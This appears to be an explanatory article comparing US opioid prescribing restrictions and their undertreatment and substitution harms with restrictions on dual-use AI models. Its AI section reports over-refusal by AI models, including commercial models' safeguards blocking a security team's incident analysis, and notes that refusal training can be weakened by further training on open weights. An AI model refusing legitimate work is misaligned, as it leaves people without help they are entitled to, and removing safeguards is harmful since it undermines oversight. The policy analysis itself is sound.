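# Substitution and undertreatment harms from restricting access to dual-use AI: what opioid prescribing restrictions can teach

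## What are undertreatment and substitution harms?

Governments or companies often limit access to products that are both useful and dangerous, such as opioid painkillers and, more recently, certain abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) models. These limits can prevent deaths and crimes, but they can also hurt people with good reason to want the product.

A patient with chronic back pain might have used the same daily dose of an opioid for eight years when her clinic adopts a ceiling on doses. Her doctor, who has seen no sign of misuse, begins a taper, a planned reduction of the dose. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* reports that after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on prescribing opioids in 2016, some health systems and states responded with strict dose limits, with few exceptions,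 whatever the patient's risk. The patient's pain may come back, and a lower dose does not reliably make her safer. In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) found more overdoses and mental health crises up to two years after a taper began.

The other case comes from computer security. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. Its team asked leading commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used a freely downloadable model on its own machines (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

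Undertreatment harm is the loss legitimate users suffer when a restriction denies them what they need. The patient's pain and the security team's lack of help are both examples. In medicine the loss is mostly pain and disability, while with AI it is help that a model refuses or gives in a weakened form.

Substitution harm is the added harm when people who cannot get one product switch to a more dangerous one. If the patient's prescription runs short and she buys pills from a dealer that turn out to contain something stronger, she has exchanged a known risk for a larger one. Switching does no harm by itself, so whether the security team's switch left anyone worse off depends on how the second model compares with the first.

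Whether a restriction reduces deaths depends partly on how many users switch to a substitute and how much deadlier it is. Suppose 100 people misuse a drug that kills 1% of its users each year, so one death is expected. If a restriction cuts off their supply, and 80 of them stop while 20 switch to a substitute ten times as deadly, expected deaths rise to two. If only five switch and the rest stop, expected deaths fall to half of one. When a share *s* of users switch to a product *r* times as deadly and the rest stop, deaths in the group fall only if *s* × *r* is less than 1. These numbers are hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out undertreatment harm. It also leaves out the people who never start misusing the drug because it is scarce, a benefit that may take years to show.

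### Two kinds of error

Anyone who restricts a product can make two kinds of error in deciding whom to turn away. A false positive blocks a legitimate user or request, and a false negative lets a dangerous one through. For a given method of telling legitimate users from dangerous ones, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. For example, a doctor who refuses fewer patients with doubtful stories will treat more people who are in pain, but will also supply more who sell their pills.

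When dangerous users are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless people. If an AI model receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious, a filter that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 90 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. The filter may still be worth using, depending on how much damage the 90 requests would have done and whether blocked users lose ten minutes or go without help they urgently need.

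Undertreatment harm comes mainly from false positives. Substitution harm can follow even a correct decision. A doctor is right to refuse oxycodone to a man who crushes and snorts it, but the man may then buy heroin instead. Better screening would therefore prevent much of the harm to legitimate users but might do little to reduce substitution.

The opioid record is worth studying because the United States restricted a product of this kind nationwide and researchers then measured what happened to patients, heroin use and deaths. It is evidence about how restrictions work, but claims about AI need their own evidence because the product, the users and the dangers all differ.

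### What opioids do

Opioids are drugs that act on a family of receptors in the brain, spinal cord and gut. They include morphine, oxycodone (the drug in OxyContin), hydrocodone (in Vicodin), heroin and fentanyl. They dull pain and can produce euphoria, but they also slow breathing, which is how an overdose kills. Naloxone, the standard antidote, displaces the drug from the receptors and can restore breathing within minutes.

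The body adapts to repeated opioid use. It develops tolerance, which means that the same dose has less effect and a patient may need more to get the same relief. It also becomes dependent on the drug, so stopping or cutting the dose quickly causes withdrawal. The symptoms include sweating, aching muscles, vomiting, diarrhoea, sleeplessness, anxiety and a strong craving for the drug. Withdrawal from opioids is seldom fatal, though people will go to great lengths to end it. The risk of death is greater afterwards, because tolerance fades within days or weeks of stopping, and a person who then goes back to their old dose can die from it.

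Opioid dependence is different from addiction. Almost anyone who takes opioids daily for long enough becomes dependent, including patients who take them exactly as prescribed. Addiction is compulsive use that continues despite harm to health, work or family. Clinicians diagnose it as opioid use disorder, and they don't count tolerance or withdrawal toward the diagnosis if a patient takes the drug only as prescribed. When doses are cut, both groups face withdrawal. Dependent patients without an addiction also face returning pain, while addicted patients face a craving that a dealer can satisfy. The distinction is not always clear, since some pain patients develop an addiction and others buy opioids illegally only to relieve their pain.

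Continuing and stopping long-term, high-dose opioid treatment both carry risks. In its revised guideline, CDC (2022) noted that patients on such treatment have a higher risk of dying from an overdose, and that studies have also linked stopping it to overdoses and mental health crises.

### From pills to heroin to fentanyl

The CDC describes American opioid deaths since the 1990s as coming in three waves, each driven by a different type of opioid. The first began when doctors started prescribing far more opioids, including for chronic pain and pain unrelated to cancer. Purdue Pharma marketed its pill OxyContin as a milder and less addictive opioid. The rate of opioid-related deaths doubled between 1999 and 2010, according to Northwestern University's *What is the Opioid Epidemic*.

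Heroin deaths began to climb rapidly in 2010, the start of the second wave. That year, Purdue also replaced the original OxyContin with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve, and researchers have since tried to establish how much this change contributed to the rise in heroin deaths.

The third wave began in 2013 with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid roughly fifty times as strong as heroin. Hospitals have used fentanyl for decades, but the fentanyl behind most of the deaths comes from illegal laboratories. Traffickers sell it as powder or press it into counterfeit pills, sometimes mixed with sedatives such as xylazine. It has now largely saturated the illegal drug supply, so a buyer who thinks he has an oxycodone tablet may well have fentanyl. Each wave is defined by the drug that drove the growth in deaths at the time, but the waves overlap, and people kept dying from prescription pills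 long after 2010.

About 806,000 Americans died of an opioid overdose between 1999 and 2023, according to CDC, and nearly ten times as many died in 2023 as in 1999. Overdose deaths from all drugs peaked at 112,418 in the twelve months to August 2023, then fell about 40%, to an estimated 66,937 in the twelve months to April 2026. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, describes this as the only enduring decline in half a century. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives a provisional total of 69,973 deaths for 2025. Of these, 44,564 involved opioids, compared with 55,296 opioid deaths in 2024. NPR's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the toll was at its lowest in roughly a decade, with fentanyl still the leading cause. Even so, the annual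 death rate in April 2026 was 19.5 per 100,000 people, compared with 1.1 in 1979.

The decline is uneven, and deaths rose by 10% or more in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado in 2025. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) reports that among fentanyl deaths in the West, the share with evidence of powder rose by 73.6% between early 2023 and the end of 2025, while the share with counterfeit pills fell by 72.4%. Powder is generally purer and stronger. In urine tests from western patients in addiction treatment, fentanyl concentrations fell by more than half up to the third quarter of 2024 and then more than tripled over the next two years. A pharmacy's oxycodone tablet contains the dose on its label, but the strength of the street alternative can change this much within a couple of years, which also changes how dangerous it is to be pushed towards it.

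Researchers disagree about why deaths rose so much and then fell. Dasgupta considers changes in the drug supply, in people's behaviour and in public health measures, and cites an estimate that factors related to COVID and its restrictions could account for up to 49% of the increase in 2020. He also notes that China's ban on fentanyl production in 2018 created an opening for producers in Mexico, a form of substitution among suppliers. With so many causes, researchers can't isolate the effect of prescribing limits from national death figures alone. The better studies compare patients or states that a restriction affected heavily with others that it barely affected.

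### How AI developers restrict access

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets through training. Which restrictions are possible depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can filter and log those requests and cut users off. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model without the developer seeing, and the developer cannot recall copies. Some companies also run open-weight models for paying customers and can add filters, but a customer who dislikes the filters can switch to another company or run the model on their own hardware.

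Developers use several kinds of restriction, often together. The most basic is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. The resulting behavior is kept when the weights are copied, though anyone who has the weights can weaken it by training the model further. Models also refuse some harmless or legitimate requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It works outside the main model, so it protects only where whoever runs the model also runs the classifier. A developer can set it to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. This safety margin means that some false positives are a deliberate policy choice.

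Providers have alternatives to refusing a request outright. One is a fallback arrangement, in which the provider sends the blocked request to a less capable model that gives the user a weaker answer. Another is trusted access, in which the provider vets certain users, such as security professionals, and gives them a model with fewer restrictions. Vetting gives the provider some knowledge of the person sending a request, so it doesn't have to guess about the request itself, but it adds paperwork and delay and excludes people who cannot prove who they are.

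These measures matter most for dual-use capabilities, which can be used to help or to harm. Much knowledge is dual-use to some degree, but two fields stand out because the helpful and harmful tasks are nearly the same and the harm can be very large. In cybersecurity, a defender who wants to repair a flaw in a program must first find it, and often has to write a working attack to show that the flaw is real. An intruder needs the same flaw and the same attack code. Someone who investigates a break-in has to read the same commands the intruder used.

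Biology has the same difficulty. Research on how a virus escapes the immune system helps people design vaccines, but could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Software that predicts whether a molecule is toxic helps chemists discard dangerous drug candidates, but would select them if its scoring were reversed. One reason to tolerate more false positives in biology than in software is that programmers can usually patch a flaw once they know of it, whereas an engineered pathogen could spread far beyond its first victims before anyone had a treatment.

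## What happened to pain patients whose opioids were cut?

In March 2016 CDC published the *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016), which gave primary care clinicians twelve recommendations. It did not cover active cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care. The guideline measures doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine with the same strength as a given dose of an opioid. According to CDC's *Providers’ Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors should reassess a patient before raising the dose to 50 MME a day, and should avoid raising it to 90 or justify the decision carefully. Both thresholds applied to dose increases. For patients already on high doses, CDC recommended a taper only if the benefits of treatment no longer outweighed the harms.

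### How advice became a limit

The recommendations were voluntary, but other institutions turned them into rules. About half the states passed laws limiting a first prescription for acute pain to seven days or less, and many insurers and pharmacies adopted similar limits, as CDC later acknowledged. *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the clinical evidence, counts 23 states with laws on dose or duration by mid-2017, and *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* gives a later count of 31.

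In 19 of the 23 states, the early laws covered only acute pain, not long-term patients. The review suggests that pressure on long-term patients came mainly from the organisations that employ doctors, which feared legal liability if their staff exceeded the guideline. These organisations can suspend a doctor's clinical privileges, which is catastrophic for the doctor's career. This is the reviewers' impression, and they found no systematic study of it. It is consistent with *Association of Opioid Dose Reduction With Opioid Overdose and Opioid Use Disorder* (DiPrete, Ranapurwala and colleagues, 2022), which observed that laws aimed at high-volume prescribers and first prescriptions had a "chilling effect", and that doctors also cut doses for chronic pain patients whom the laws did not target.

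*Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality* (Yang, Prajapati and colleagues, 2025) reports that total opioid prescriptions in the United States fell by almost 60% between 2011 and 2020. After the guideline appeared, about 53% of patients on high-dose, long-term treatment went to a lower dose or stopped. The guideline probably sped up a decline in prescribing that had begun in 2012.

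In its 2022 revision, CDC listed ways others had misapplied its advice. Doctors had tapered patients quickly or stopped their opioids without their agreement, and some had dismissed patients. Institutions had treated the dose thresholds as fixed ceilings and applied them to people with cancer and to medicines that treat addiction. CDC wrote that these actions had contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour. *Opioid deprescribing*, a 2025 review, gives much the same account.

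CDC's revision moved most specific doses and durations from the recommendations to the supporting text. CDC had received about 5,500 public comments on a draft. Some commenters complained that vague advice would leave doctors without practical help, while others feared that any number in the guideline would again be written into law. In the new guideline, CDC advises clinicians to avoid stopping opioids abruptly, especially from high doses, and to avoid dismissing patients. It also separates advice on starting opioids from advice on patients who already take them. CDC cannot repeal state laws or insurers' policies, so existing limits stayed in force unless the states or insurers changed them.

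### The first large study of tapering

Doctors had some reason to expect lower doses to be safer. Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, cite research in which patients taking 50 to 99 MME a day had twice the overdose death risk of those taking less than 20, and patients taking 100 or more had up to nine times the risk. The evidence reviews behind CDC's revision also found that opioids improved chronic pain only slightly in the short term, and that evidence on longer use was sparse. But comparing high-dose patients with low-dose patients does not show what happens when a patient's dose is cut.

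*Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) examined dose reductions in the insurance records of 113,618 patients who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day for a year. The researchers counted a taper when a patient's average daily dose fell by at least 15% in any of six overlapping 60-day windows over seven months, a definition quoted in AAFP's *What are the risks of tapering chronic opioids?* One patient in four had such a reduction, according to the International Association for the Study of Pain. The researchers then looked for emergency visits and hospital admissions for up to a year.

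Patients had 9.3 overdose events per 100 person-years after a taper, compared with 5.5 without one. (A hundred person-years is equivalent to 100 patients followed for a year.) 2 Minute Medicine's *dose tapering might be associated with increased risk of overdose* (2021) gives the adjusted ratio as 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 1.85). The rates of mental health crises (depression, anxiety or a suicide attempt that brought the patient to hospital) were 7.6 and 3.3, a ratio of 2.28. Faster tapers had worse results. Each additional 10% in the steepest monthly cut was associated with a 9% higher rate of overdose events and an 18% higher rate of crises. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded patients who had stopped opioids completely, according to a passage reproduced in Drug War Facts' *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis*.

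The term "overdose events" is misleading here because it includes hospital visits for withdrawal. Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues report in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (2022) that the same study's ratio was 1.3 for overdose alone and 2.4 for suicide attempts. Insurance records also don't show who wanted the taper, so the study combines patients who asked for a lower dose with patients who didn't want one. Agnoli concluded in UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021) that patients "need significant support" to reduce their opioids safely.

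### Were the patients already in trouble?

Doctors do not choose patients for tapers at random. A doctor may cut the dose after noticing early refills or hearing that a patient has started drinking again, and the patient may later overdose because of the same problem. Epidemiologists call this confounding. The underlying problem makes both the taper and the overdose more likely, so the two occur together even if the taper does no harm.

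Confounding can make tapering appear to raise the risk of overdose substantially even when it has no effect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have an unrecorded addiction and a 10% yearly risk of overdose, while the other 900 have a 1% risk. Doctors taper half of the first group and a tenth of the second, and tapering doesn't change any patient's risk. The expected number of overdoses in a year is 5.9 among the 140 tapered patients, a rate of 4.2%, and 13.1 among the remaining 860, a rate of 1.5%. A researcher who didn't know about the addictions would conclude that tapering nearly triples the risk. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded diagnoses, but not for what a doctor noticed and never wrote down.

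Fenton and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing each patient's record before a taper with the same patient's record 12 to 24 months after it began. The study covered 19,377 tapered patients from the same group. It left out the first year after the taper began because earlier research had already shown that year to be risky. Anything constant about a patient, such as sex or a lifelong tendency to depression, cannot explain a difference between the two periods. Overdose or withdrawal events rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 person-years (adjusted ratio 1.57), and mental health crises rose from 3.0 to 4.4 (ratio 1.52). For overdose alone, the ratio was 1.40. The researchers had predicted that all of these rates would fall once patients settled at a lower dose.

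This design does not rule out causes that change with time. If a patient became addicted shortly before the taper, the addiction could account for both the taper and the later overdose. Patients also entered the study only after a year on a stable dose, so the period before the taper may have been unusually calm for some of them, and their rates might have risen even without a taper. When Fenton and colleagues added patients who had not initially tapered, the association remained, so an unusually calm period is less likely to be the whole explanation.

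They also found that overdoses had nearly doubled among patients whose dose had returned to about its old level by the start of the second year (a ratio of 1.93), but had not risen among those who had stopped opioids (0.86, with an interval of 0.62 to 1.20). This complicates the idea that a low dose is itself the danger. Lost tolerance could explain some of the difference, and the patients who managed to stop may have been the ones who were doing well.

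### An imitation trial and a smaller effect

A randomised trial of tapering would settle the matter, but Larochelle and colleagues had only insurance records, so they designed their analysis to resemble such a trial. They used the same database as Agnoli and colleagues and analysed 415,123 episodes of stable treatment among 199,836 people. They first excluded anyone with signs of misuse, including a diagnosis of substance use, more than three prescribers, or repeated early refills. This removed many of the patients whom a doctor might taper because of existing problems.

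A patient has to stay alive and under observation long enough to go through a taper, so a careless analysis counts months in which the patient could not have died in the taper's favor. To avoid this error, the researchers made three copies of each patient's record and assigned one to each strategy: a steady dose, a taper or an abrupt stop. They dropped a copy once the patient's actual dose no longer matched its strategy, and gave extra weight to some of the remaining copies so that the three groups were similar in age, dose, mental illness and other recorded traits.

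Over the following months, an estimated 0.96% of patients on a steady dose had a recorded opioid overdose or suicidal crisis, compared with 1.10% of patients who tapered (risk ratio 1.15, confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). The risk ratio for stopping abruptly was 1.34, but abrupt stops made up under 2% of episodes, and the confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.79 is compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to a 79% higher one.

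The two studies found very different absolute increases in harm. The figures from Agnoli and colleagues imply one extra overdose or withdrawal event for every 26 patients followed for a year after a taper, while those from Larochelle and colleagues imply one extra overdose or suicidal crisis for about every 670 patients. Some of the gap arises because the studies counted different events. The ratios for overdose alone are much closer, at 1.3 and 1.16, and the second could be due to chance. The ratios for suicidal behaviour still differ widely.

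Larochelle and colleagues conclude that confounding and bias probably inflated earlier estimates. A study of veterans had found ratios between 1.7 and 6.8 for suicide or overdose after treatment stopped, and a study of Oregon Medicaid patients had found a ratio of 4.5 for suicide after a taper. Larochelle and colleagues' estimate is the better one for patients with no sign of misuse who go through a moderate taper. Their estimate is less informative about deep cuts, because the typical tapered patient was still taking about 70% of the original dose nine months later. They also could not see deaths that occurred without medical contact, as overdose deaths at home often do.

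### Fast cuts and sudden stops

The North Carolina study by DiPrete and colleagues did include those deaths, because it linked insurance claims to death records. It followed 19,443 privately insured adults who had taken at least 90 MME a day for about three months. The researchers compared patients who had ever had a rapid reduction, defined as more than the 10% a week that CDC advised as a maximum in 2016, with patients whose dose had stayed level, risen or come down more slowly. In the first year, the hazard ratio for overdose (the ratio of the two groups' overdose rates) was 1.43, with a confidence interval that included no effect. In years two to four it was 1.95, with an interval of 1.31 to 2.90. After two years, about six more patients per 1,000 had overdosed in the rapid-reduction group.

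Patients whose doses were lowered slowly had the lowest risk, but only for the first six to nine months. The researchers excluded people with an earlier overdose or a recorded opioid use disorder, but could not identify undiagnosed addiction.

*Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* (Kennedy, Crabtree and colleagues, 2022) examined 14,037 people on long-term opioids for pain, drawn from a random sample of British Columbia residents. Stopping raised the hazard of overdose by 44% among people with no diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Among people with the diagnosis, stopping multiplied the hazard by 2.52 if they had recently received methadone, buprenorphine or a similar medicine for addiction, and by 3.18 if they had not. Some of these patients may have replaced their prescription with street drugs, and fentanyl was involved in most overdose deaths in the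 province at the time.

Tapering had no clear effect on overdoses among people without an addiction diagnosis (1.14, interval 0.84 to 1.53). Among people with an addiction who were not receiving medicine for it, overdoses were about 70% lower during a taper. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that these patients may have had closer supervision, or that doctors tapered them because they were already getting better. In the second case, confounding would make tapering look safer than it is.

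Much of the study's disagreement with Agnoli and colleagues comes from its lower-dose patients and its broad definitions of tapering and stopping. About 70% of the Canadian patients took less than 50 MME a day and would not have qualified for the American study. A total reduction of 10% counted as a taper, and any gap of seven days or more after a prescription should have run out counted as stopping. At least one such gap occurred in 91% of patients, and many of these gaps must have been lapses, with no decision by a doctor to end treatment. The study is therefore good evidence that time without the medicine is dangerous, but weaker evidence about what happens when a clinic withdraws it for good.

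### Results from 2025

More recent studies have had less consistent findings. Zhou and colleagues studied 12,866 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system in Southern California who had recently completed six months on at least 50 MME a day. Those who began a taper within the next three months had about half the hazard of overdose over the following year (hazard ratio 0.52, interval 0.33 to 0.82). Only 75 people overdosed, so a few more or fewer overdoses would have changed the estimate noticeably.

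The researchers credit Kaiser's programme with reducing opioids safely. It may well have helped, but they had no similar patients outside the programme for comparison. The patients were also at an earlier stage, and a high dose may be easier to reduce after six months than after a patient has relied on it for years.

Yang and colleagues found mixed results in the Medicare records of people aged 65 and over with chronic pain. They matched each person who overdosed, was newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder or died from any cause with two similar people who had not, and compared how their doses had changed over the previous four months. Rapid tapering, a reduction of more than 40% a month, was associated with lower odds of overdose (odds ratio 0.74) and opioid use disorder (0.53), but higher odds of death (1.28). Patients whose doses rose did worse on all three measures.

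The increase in deaths is hard to interpret because people who are dying often spend weeks in hospital, where they do not collect prescriptions from a pharmacy, and in these records that would look like a rapid taper. The same problem affects *Unsupervised machine learning identifies opioid taper reversal patterns in a longitudinal cohort*, which grouped patients by how their doses changed over time. There were 79 deaths per 1,000 patients in a group of 13,025, 73% of whom were off opioids after a year, compared with 36 per 1,000 in a group of 16,965, almost all of whom stayed on opioids. Illness could explain both why more patients in the first group stopped opioids and why more of them died.

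More studies of this kind will not remove the doubt. Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, in *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, found 15 observational studies with 826,726 participants. Fourteen relied on administrative data, and the reviewers judged that ten of the 15 had adjusted properly for differences between patients. Confounding is especially troublesome in studies of suicide because severe pain is itself among the most consistent predictors. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* describes a different approach, a plan to interview the families and friends of people who killed themselves after an opioid reduction, to learn what else was happening in their lives.

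### Patients who could not find a doctor

Some patients lost their prescriber because the doctor retired, moved or stopped prescribing opioids. To find out how easily such patients could find a new doctor, Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues had research assistants phone 194 Michigan clinics in 2018 for *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids* (2019). All the clinics had already said that they were taking new patients and accepted the relevant insurance. Each caller claimed to be looking for a doctor for their mother, and asked whether her taking opioids for pain would be a problem.

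Seventy-nine clinics, or 40.7%, said they would not accept the caller's imaginary mother as a patient. Another 81 offered an appointment, and most of the rest asked for details. She was described as a low-risk patient who took two or three of the weakest common oxycodone tablets a day for an old back injury, a dose far below any threshold in CDC's guideline. Her type of insurance made no difference, but the odds of acceptance were about three times as high at clinics with more than three practitioners as at those with only one. In a North Carolina Medical Board survey, 13% of practitioners said they had stopped accepting such patients, so surveys that ask practitioners directly may understate how often this happens.

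The University of Michigan's *Patients who take opioids for pain can't get in the door* describes how the same researchers repeated the exercise in 2019 with 452 clinics in nine states. Each clinic received two calls. In one, the caller said the patient's last doctor had retired. In the other, the caller said the doctor had stopped prescribing opioids, which a receptionist might take as a hint of misuse. Of the clinics, 43% said on both calls that their doctors would not prescribe opioids, and 32% said on both calls that they might. The other 25% gave different answers on the two calls.

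These calls measured what receptionists said, and some doctors might have been more flexible. Neither study has a comparison from before 2016, so they cannot show how many of the refusals were due to the new limits. They do show that patients with no sign of misuse had to search for care. A clinic that turned these patients away also lost the chance to taper them slowly or to notice an addiction.

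People with cancer faced a related problem, although CDC's guideline had excluded active cancer treatment from the start. CDC says others wrongly applied the guideline's limits to these patients, and lists them among those at risk of inadequate pain treatment, but it gives no figures. The tapering studies don't provide any either, because most exclude patients with cancer to study chronic pain alone. The claim that cancer patients were affected is well supported, but this evidence doesn't show how many went without adequate relief or for how long.

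### How large was the harm, and for whom?

The risk of a taper rises sharply with the starting dose, so strict dose ceilings most affected the patients for whom a reduction was most dangerous. Larochelle and colleagues found that patients who had been taking 50 to 89 MME a day had no more overdoses or suicidal crises after a taper than on a steady dose. At 90 to 199 MME, the share with such an event rose from 1.02% on a steady dose to 1.23% after a taper. At 200 MME or more, it rose from 1.25% to 1.64%, or about one extra event for every 260 patients. Fenton and colleagues found that overdose and withdrawal events doubled and mental health crises rose two and a half times among patients who started at 300 MME or more, while the increases at 50 to 89 MME were small enough to be due to chance.

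For a long-term patient with no sign of misuse, a moderate taper probably adds a small risk of overdose or suicidal crisis. But at the average increase that Larochelle and colleagues estimated, a policy that tapered a million such patients would lead to roughly 1,500 additional events within a year. They found no offsetting fall in overdoses among these patients, and concluded that the evidence does not support compulsory tapers. Studies of existing patients cannot measure the wider benefits of lower prescribing, such as fewer new addictions.

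Stopping opioids is much more dangerous for patients with an opioid use disorder. In British Columbia, patients with the disorder who were not receiving medicine for it had 9.9 overdoses per 100 person-years, about ten times the rate among other patients. Their risk roughly tripled during time without their prescribed opioids. The burden also falls unevenly by race. The CDC cites a study in which clinicians who saw evidence of misuse were substantially more likely to stop opioids for Black patients than for white patients.

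The most common harm is probably pain, which the large studies did not measure because they relied on insurance claims, and those don't record how much a patient hurts. A systematic review cited by Larochelle and colleagues found low-quality evidence that pain and daily functioning improve after a taper, and Fenton and colleagues note that small studies with such results involved patients who had proper support. But many reports describe forced tapers that left patients in withdrawal, in worse pain and sometimes suicidal, and these led the Food and Drug Administration to issue a warning in 2019. A patient who chooses a slow taper with a doctor's help may end up no worse off. There is no reliable estimate of how much pain remained for patients whose tapers were forced or unsupported.

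## Did losing prescription opioids send people to heroin and fentanyl?

Insurance records show when a patient stops collecting opioids from a pharmacy, but not what the patient buys from a dealer afterwards. The best evidence on substitution therefore comes from people who misused OxyContin. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma changed the tablet. The change hardly affected patients who swallowed it whole, but it cut off many people who crushed it to get high. Heroin deaths began to climb within weeks, and they rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. The new tablet very probably caused a substantial part of that rise. It is less certain whether it also led to the much larger number of fentanyl deaths that followed.

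### A tablet that would not crush

OxyContin releases oxycodone over twelve hours, so a tablet can contain more of the drug (10 to 80 mg) than a tablet of Percocet, another oxycodone pill (2.5 to 10 mg). Anyone who crushed the original tablet could snort or inject the whole dose at once. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) describes a new version of the tablet that turned gummy when crushed, which made it much harder to snort or inject. This was an abuse-deterrent reformulation, a change that makes a drug harder to misuse without altering its medical effect.

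Users had little chance to avoid the change. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet on 5 August without public notice, and from 9 August it shipped only the new one, at the same price. No other company could legally make OxyContin, so no rival could keep selling a crushable version. The old tablets fell from 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011 to 0.6% that December (figures cited in Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018, *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*). Some people learned to defeat the new tablet by baking it, freezing it or soaking it in solvents, and anyone could still swallow more pills than prescribed. Even so, self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

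Heroin was a ready substitute because it acts on the same receptors and had become cheap. Adjusted for inflation, a pure gram cost over $3,000 in 1981 but under $500 by 2012. Dealers supplied from Mexico had also moved into suburbs and rural areas, where customers ordered by phone and drivers delivered. Newcomers could smoke or snort the purer heroin instead of starting by injecting it. *Intertwined Epidemics* roughly compares street prices. In the early 2000s, OxyContin cost about $0.50 per milligram and pure heroin $0.56, but an injecting user needed only a third to a half as much heroin for the same effect. On those figures, a heroin user paid 37% to 56% of what an OxyContin user did.

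### Comparing more and less exposed states

The new tablet replaced the old one everywhere at once, so no state could serve as an unaffected comparison. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states where the change should have mattered a lot with states where it should have mattered little. They measured each state's exposure by the share of residents aged 12 and over who reported in a national survey, between 2004 and 2009, that they had taken OxyContin without a prescription or only for the feeling it caused. The share ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island.

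For each state *i* and year *t*, they estimated:

deaths(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *g*(*t*) + *d*(*t*) × misuse(*i*) + error

Here "deaths" means heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The term *a* accounts for lasting differences between states, and *g* accounts for anything that changed nationwide in a given year, such as a general fall in the price of heroin. The term *d* is the number of additional deaths per 100,000, compared with 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, *d* should be close to zero before 2010 and rise afterwards.

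The comparison only makes sense if the new tablet reduced misuse more in the exposed states, and it did. OxyContin misuse fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been most common and rose slightly in the quarter where it had been least common.

The method also assumes that without the new tablet, heroin deaths would have followed the same trend in both kinds of state. Nobody can test that directly, but data from before 2010 give it some support. Exposed states had no more heroin deaths than the others (the correlation was 0.019), and their heroin deaths were not growing faster.

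Heroin death rates diverged across states after 2010. By 2013, each percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with about 2.5 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The gap between Illinois and Rhode Island was less than a full point, so one standard deviation, about 0.23 points, is a more realistic difference. A state with misuse that much higher had 0.57 additional deaths per 100,000; the average before the change was about 1.06. Publicly funded clinics in states with more earlier misuse also admitted many more people for heroin treatment, so the rise in deaths probably reflects more people using heroin, not just a deadlier supply.

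Alpert and colleagues checked whether something other than the tablet could explain this pattern. A general crackdown on painkillers should have affected states with high misuse of any painkiller, but only OxyContin misuse predicted the increase in heroin deaths. The result held when they measured exposure by how much oxycodone a state received relative to hydrocodone, a similar drug that Purdue's change did not affect. It also held when they excluded Florida, which was closing its "pill mills" around the same time.

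The paper's most quoted figure, that the new tablet was responsible for as much as 80% of the increase in heroin deaths, needs more caution. The national heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013, and Alpert and colleagues calculated that it would have risen by only 21% without the tablet. To do this, they estimated what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse. No such state exists, so they had to extend a straight line beyond the data, as they acknowledge. In the abstract of their earlier working paper, they attributed "a substantial share" of the increase to the tablet, and the evidence supports that wording better than a precise percentage.

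### Did fewer people die overall?

The new tablet would still have saved lives if deaths from pills had fallen by more than heroin deaths rose, but the evidence on pill deaths is much weaker. In the simplest model, Alpert and colleagues found 1.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 from opioids other than heroin for each point of earlier misuse. Adjusting for other differences between states shrank the decrease to 0.3, and some versions of the analysis showed an increase. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Opioid deaths were already growing faster in exposed states before 2010, which makes any later change harder to detect.

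The results were clearer for narrower categories of deaths. Deaths involving only natural and semisynthetic opioids, the group that includes oxycodone, seemed to fall, while deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl seemed to rise. The estimates for overdoses from all drugs together were positive but too imprecise to show a rise or a fall. Alpert and colleagues conclude that substitution "completely unraveled the benefits" of the new tablet. That conclusion is too strong, because their estimates are compatible with either a modest net saving of lives or a modest net loss.

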